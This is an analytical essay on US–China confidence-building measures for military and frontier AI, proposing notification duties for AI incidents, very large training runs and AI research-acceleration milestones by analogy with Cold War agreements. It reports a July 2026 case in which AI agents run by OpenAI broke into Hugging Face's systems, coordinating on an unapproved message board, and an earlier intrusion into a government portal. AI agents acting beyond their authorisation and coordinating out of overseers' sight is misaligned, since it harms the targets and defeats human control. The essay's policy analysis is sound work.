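The most specific ideas come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, they published an American and a Chinese view together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

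According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026), Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang wants to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the term for different amounts of machine autonomy.

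These are rules of conduct, so the closest model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned aiming weapons and simulating attacks. A captain could see where another ship's guns were pointing, but the victim of a cyberattack usually cannot tell whether a person ordered it.

Jiang's third idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. These cases are close to those in Article 2 of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which covers accidental, unauthorised and other unexplained incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed Jiang's proposals.

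In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) took the 1963 Hotline as a model and argued that the two countries should not wait for AI's version of the Cuban missile crisis before setting one up. Washington and Moscow signed the 1988 Launch Notification Agreement without a recent scare, which partly supports this argument.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and have no enforcement or verification. This seems right, but Lonergan defines such measures as voluntary and non-binding. That definition fits the September understandings better than the five US–Soviet agreements, which were binding.

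Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The best precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff could send an urgent message in September 2001 partly because they exchanged routine ones every day. The institute's CATALINK project, which aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflict, is closer to the Hotline.

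Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes the 1998 US–China maritime consultation agreement as its model. It proposes a standing body that would define AI incidents, share information about them, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists would have their own subgroups. It argues that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a mixed example, because China has skipped or cancelled some.

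Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is the most doubtful about Cold War models. In a November 2026 project paper, it questions whether superpower arms control can work among three nuclear peers, and looks instead for smaller measures on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, outside traditional treaties. Its doubts apply less to notification than to limits on weapons. A duty to notify can work between two countries, and China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009.

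### Three illustrative duties

The three duties below illustrate what a drafter might write by adapting the US–Soviet agreements to AI. Neither government has proposed them.

1. If an AI system under one party's jurisdiction does something unauthorised that the other party could mistake for a deliberate attack, the first party shall notify the other immediately, even if the incident is already over.
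2. Each party shall give at least 30 days' notice of any training run under its jurisdiction that will use more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
3. When a developer under one party's jurisdiction determines that AI has doubled the pace of its progress, that party shall notify the other within 14 days.

| | AI incident | Very large training run | AI research automation milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
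| Closest model | 1971 agreement, Articles 2 and 3 | 1988 agreement | None of the five |
| Event | An AI system acts without authorisation | A developer plans a run above the threshold | AI doubles the pace of a developer's progress |
| Qualifier | The other side "could mistake" it for an attack | None | The doubling is plausibly due to AI |
| Deadline | Immediately, and within two hours of the government learning of it | 30 days before the run starts | 14 days after a written determination |
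| Who judges | The notifying government | The developer, by counting | The developer, then its government |
| Channel | AI incident channel, in writing | The same, in a fixed format | The same, with discussion at the AI dialogue |
| Means of checking | The victim's computer records | Rough estimates from chips and electricity | Outside evaluators, if the developer admits them |

The incident duty corrects two faults in the 1971 text. It still applies after the danger has passed, and its time limit starts at a definite moment, when the government learns of the incident.

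Software can act in much less than two hours, so a notice would probably arrive after the first automated responses on both sides. It could still reach the other government before its leaders had decided to retaliate.

The channel should carry text, because a written notice can arrive even when Chinese officials are refusing calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes, in an article that AsiaOne quotes, that the top leadership may take days or longer to decide how to respond, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until then.

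Text does not help when China has to send the notice, because officials who need days to agree on a position cannot meet a two-hour deadline. Fixed messages, like the secret ATOM codes of 1976, might help if the leadership authorised a duty officer in advance to send the simplest of them, such as one meaning "this was not ordered and we are trying to stop it".

### Is a training run like a missile launch?

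A very large training run resembles a missile launch in that it is deliberate, takes a lot of preparation, and starts on a date the developer chooses. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Together they perform 10²⁰ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A developer that has to reserve that many chips for almost four months can easily give 30 days' notice.

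Training runs are harder to count than missile launches, which are distinct events. A developer can split a run, pause it, or plan for just under the threshold and extend it later. The threshold would have to include all the computing that goes into one model, including later rounds of training. It would also have to apply to computers abroad, because Chinese companies have trained models in foreign data centres.

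The threshold would also go out of date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing used to train it and the research advances that get more out of each operation. If research advances made training three times as efficient in a year, a developer could match this year's 10²⁷-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations and would not have to report it. A computing threshold does not measure these advances, and Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI is now speeding them up.

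The other side could check a notice of a training run only roughly. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, and analysts can estimate how many chips it holds. But chips that train a new model look much like chips that answer users' questions. In 1988 the United States could compare each notice with a launch it had detected, but nobody can yet do the same for a training run.

A more basic problem is that nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack, since it doesn't set off the other side's warning systems as a missile test does. China would learn from notice of a run how fast American companies were moving. That may be worth knowing, but sharing it would be closer to the data exchanges in arms control treaties than to the purpose of the 1988 agreement.

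### Would the July 2026 incident have required notice?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved.

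The first duty probably would not have required Washington to notify Beijing. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so Chinese officials had little reason to mistake the break-in for an American attack on China. The duty might have applied if the agents had tampered with models that Chinese companies keep on the site, and certainly would have if they had broken into a similar platform in China. It also would not have covered the June intrusion into an Australian government portal, because the victim was neither American nor Chinese.

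Requiring notice of any "serious" incident would cover both cases. But Washington would then have to report an American company's failures to its main rival even when they posed no danger to China, and it would probably refuse to sign. Beijing would have the same objection. Chinese developers could still learn from how the agents behaved, as American developers could from a Chinese case. The routine exchange of information that Godek and Elmgren propose seems better suited to sharing those lessons than an emergency line.

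A narrower version of the duty could depend on location rather than the government's judgment, as Article 4 of the 1971 agreement did for missile launches. Each side would report any unauthorised AI intrusion into computers on the other's territory. This would be easier to apply, though attackers often route their traffic through several countries, and a company might not know at first which country's computers its agents had entered.

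The July incident also shows how little a government may know at the start. The investigators did not publish their findings until 26 August, so a notice sent within two hours could hardly have explained the agents' behaviour. But if the victim had been Chinese, even a short message saying that OpenAI's agents were responsible and that nobody had ordered the attack would have been worth sending.

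### Could METR's finding trigger a notice?

The third duty depends on measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The best public attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

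The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range when METR made other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
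| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

A treaty threshold of 2 would fall inside both ranges and slightly above the main estimate. An honest American official reading these figures in November could have concluded that the duty applied or that it did not. METR also had to judge how much of the current acceleration was due to AI. It guessed perhaps 80 per cent, and considered that figure very uncertain.

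Beijing could not have checked either judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include Chinese companies, so Anthropic would have even more reason to leave the evidence out of an official notice to China.

The finding could still work as a trigger if the two governments agreed to rely on the evaluator's published conclusion rather than the evidence behind it. Anyone can check whether and when a conclusion was published. METR also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. But Beijing might not trust an American evaluator, and the arrangement would be one-sided unless a comparable group had the same access to Chinese developers.

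China would also have learned nothing new from a notice about Anthropic. On 2 November the company disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The Chinese news site DoNews reported this the next day, in 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026). Beijing can read about American companies in the press, as Moscow could about American false alarms. A milestone duty could help correct the imbalance, but Beijing would therefore have to give up more than Washington.

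### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic's threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. A doubling in the pace of progress could also meet it. For that, the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even more acceleration.

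On 10 November Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the required acceleration from current models. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

A duty to notify should cover expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Test scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it, and Anthropic has admitted that in the past it recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. If the duty covered only observed acceleration, notices would therefore come late. The 1988 agreement also requires notice in advance, when a government plans a launch.

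But expecting acceleration is a belief about the future, unlike planning a launch, which is a decision with orders and a date. Beijing would find it almost impossible to prove that an American company had expected acceleration and kept quiet. Two honest companies with the same data might also reach different conclusions. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the other way.

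A government's expectations about AI progress can also be wrong. Notice of a missile launch that never happens is harmless after four days, but a mistaken notice of rapid AI progress might lead the other country to speed up its own programme. A government could also exaggerate its expectations to look stronger before a negotiation.

A treaty could reduce these problems by making the duty depend on a written determination, as in the illustration. The notice would have to state whether the acceleration was observed or expected, and a notice of expected acceleration would lapse after, say, six months unless the developer confirmed it. Beijing could then complain about a specific document that Washington had failed to report. But a developer could avoid the duty by never writing the determination down. To prevent this, the two governments would have to require regular assessments, which is a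 much bigger commitment than giving notice.

The definition of "doubling" matters too. Anthropic had to clarify it in version 3.1 of the policy because readers could take it to mean either doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra's rough calculation shows how far apart these are:

- More computing also drives progress, so research advances must come more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the figure at about 2 to 3 times.
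- Research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, output rises with the square root of labour. Advances that come 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore require 4 to 9 times the labour.
- New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

On this estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its overall progress. If two governments signed an agreement that used the word "doubling" without defining it, their interpretations could differ by years of normal progress.

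### Companies hold the facts

In 1988 the two governments owned the missiles and chose the launch dates. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems in the United States, so officials may learn of an incident or a milestone only if a company tells them. Even companies' published reports may not help much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

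Other treaties have covered privately run facilities. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China are parties, requires governments to report certain accidents at facilities run by companies under their jurisdiction. An AI agreement could work the same way, but each government would first need the legal power to make companies report, which in the United States might require a new law. The five US–Soviet agreements were easier to conclude because they mostly bound the president's own officials. An agreement that relied on company reports would lose some of that advantage.

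Some companies may not object. In September OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends bringing in outside experts because both governments have gaps in what they know. Private development can even help, according to Perry World House, because companies have published some of their standards and testing practices, which negotiators can refer to without exposing secret programmes.

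### What the other side can't see

Notifying the other side worked well for missile launches, which it could detect, but poorly for false alarms, which were easy to hide. An AI research milestone is even less visible than a false alarm, because the evidence is spread across internal test results, staff habits and computing records.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's survey of how employees used its model gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Outside evaluators can do better, but METR needed weeks inside the company and still reached an uncertain result.

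Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings for AI from the test ban talks of early 1963, when Washington and Moscow argued over how many on-site inspections to allow each year and never agreed. A duty to notify is easier to accept than a ban because neither side has to prove that something did not happen. But a government that receives no milestone notices has the same problem the inspectors would have had, because it cannot tell whether there was nothing to report.

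The objection is weaker for incidents, because the victim may already have detected the intrusion. However, it usually lacks proof of who was responsible. Warning systems can trace a missile to its launch site, but an AI agent's traffic may not reveal who was behind it. Notifying the other side would therefore amount to an admission, and a government that thought the intrusion would never be traced might prefer to stay silent. Silence is riskier when the victim has noticed the attack and already suspects the right country. The duty to notify is most likely to work in those cases, which are also the most dangerous.

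### What a notice gives away

A notice that an AI agent got through a particular defence may show the other side how to do the same, which is a serious problem if the flaw is in software that both countries use and is still unfixed. The notice should therefore leave out the method. It need only identify the affected system, admit responsibility, state that nobody ordered the action and describe what is being done to stop it. The 1988 agreement allows similar vagueness by letting a government describe a submarine's launch area as a quarter of an ocean.

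A milestone notice might reveal less about who is ahead than it seems to. The threshold compares a developer's pace with its own earlier pace, so a company far behind the leaders could double its pace and still be behind. A notice giving only the date of the determination would not tell the other side how capable the newest models were. Even so, the notice would be sensitive while each government suspects the other of trying to take advantage. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe accusations of AI theft and general mistrust as obstacles even to the incident channel.

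The other side can also misunderstand a notice. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Similarly, if the United States reported that a company had paused a dangerous model, Beijing might see the message as cover for a military programme. Fixed formats would reduce this risk, since a launch notice with a date and two locations is hard to misread. They work less well for new kinds of incident, where officials may need to explain something the form doesn't cover.

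### Fast software, slow treaties

Singer (2026) warns in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that an agreement limited to what the two sides can accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes. The history of Anthropic's threshold supports this, since Anthropic brought versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026. By contrast, the Hotline's first major upgrade took more than six years to enter service.

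A partial answer is to keep the duty stable and put the details in an annex or protocol that is easier to change, as the 1963 and 1987 agreements did. An AI agreement could put the computing threshold, the definition of a milestone and the message formats in an annex that officials review every six months. Both sides would still have to agree on each change, so either could block one that hurt its interests.

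Perry World House argues that people overstate the problem of speed. In its view, the pace at which armed forces can absorb AI matters more than the pace at which the technology improves, and absorption is slow enough for agreements to stay relevant for years. This argument is persuasive for rules about nuclear command systems, which armed forces test at length and replace slowly. It is much less persuasive for rules about a research milestone, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready.

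The incident duty should stay useful the longest of the three. It depends on how the other side could interpret an event, not on how the AI works, so the same wording could apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

### Notice without limits

Even a perfect notice would not stop a dangerous AI system. Some people see the lack of enforceable limits as a strength. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but opposes letting them drift towards enforceable limits on AI. It warns that these could let other countries catch up with the United States. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of limits that began with talks.

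Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) would take the talks further, calling for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss how fast they should develop the most advanced AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

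The US–Soviet agreements did not stop missile testing either, and it continued after 1988. Notice of launches was still useful because it addressed the danger that one side would mistake a test for an attack. The same reasoning supports the incident duty, since a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody had ordered.

The comparison does not work well for a duty to give notice of AI milestones. If AI begins to improve itself faster than people can supervise it, the danger comes from the systems themselves, and it remains even if Beijing understands exactly what an American company is doing. Notice could give the other government time to prepare or to ask for talks. But that government might use the time to speed up its own work, and none of the five agreements offers a way to prevent that.
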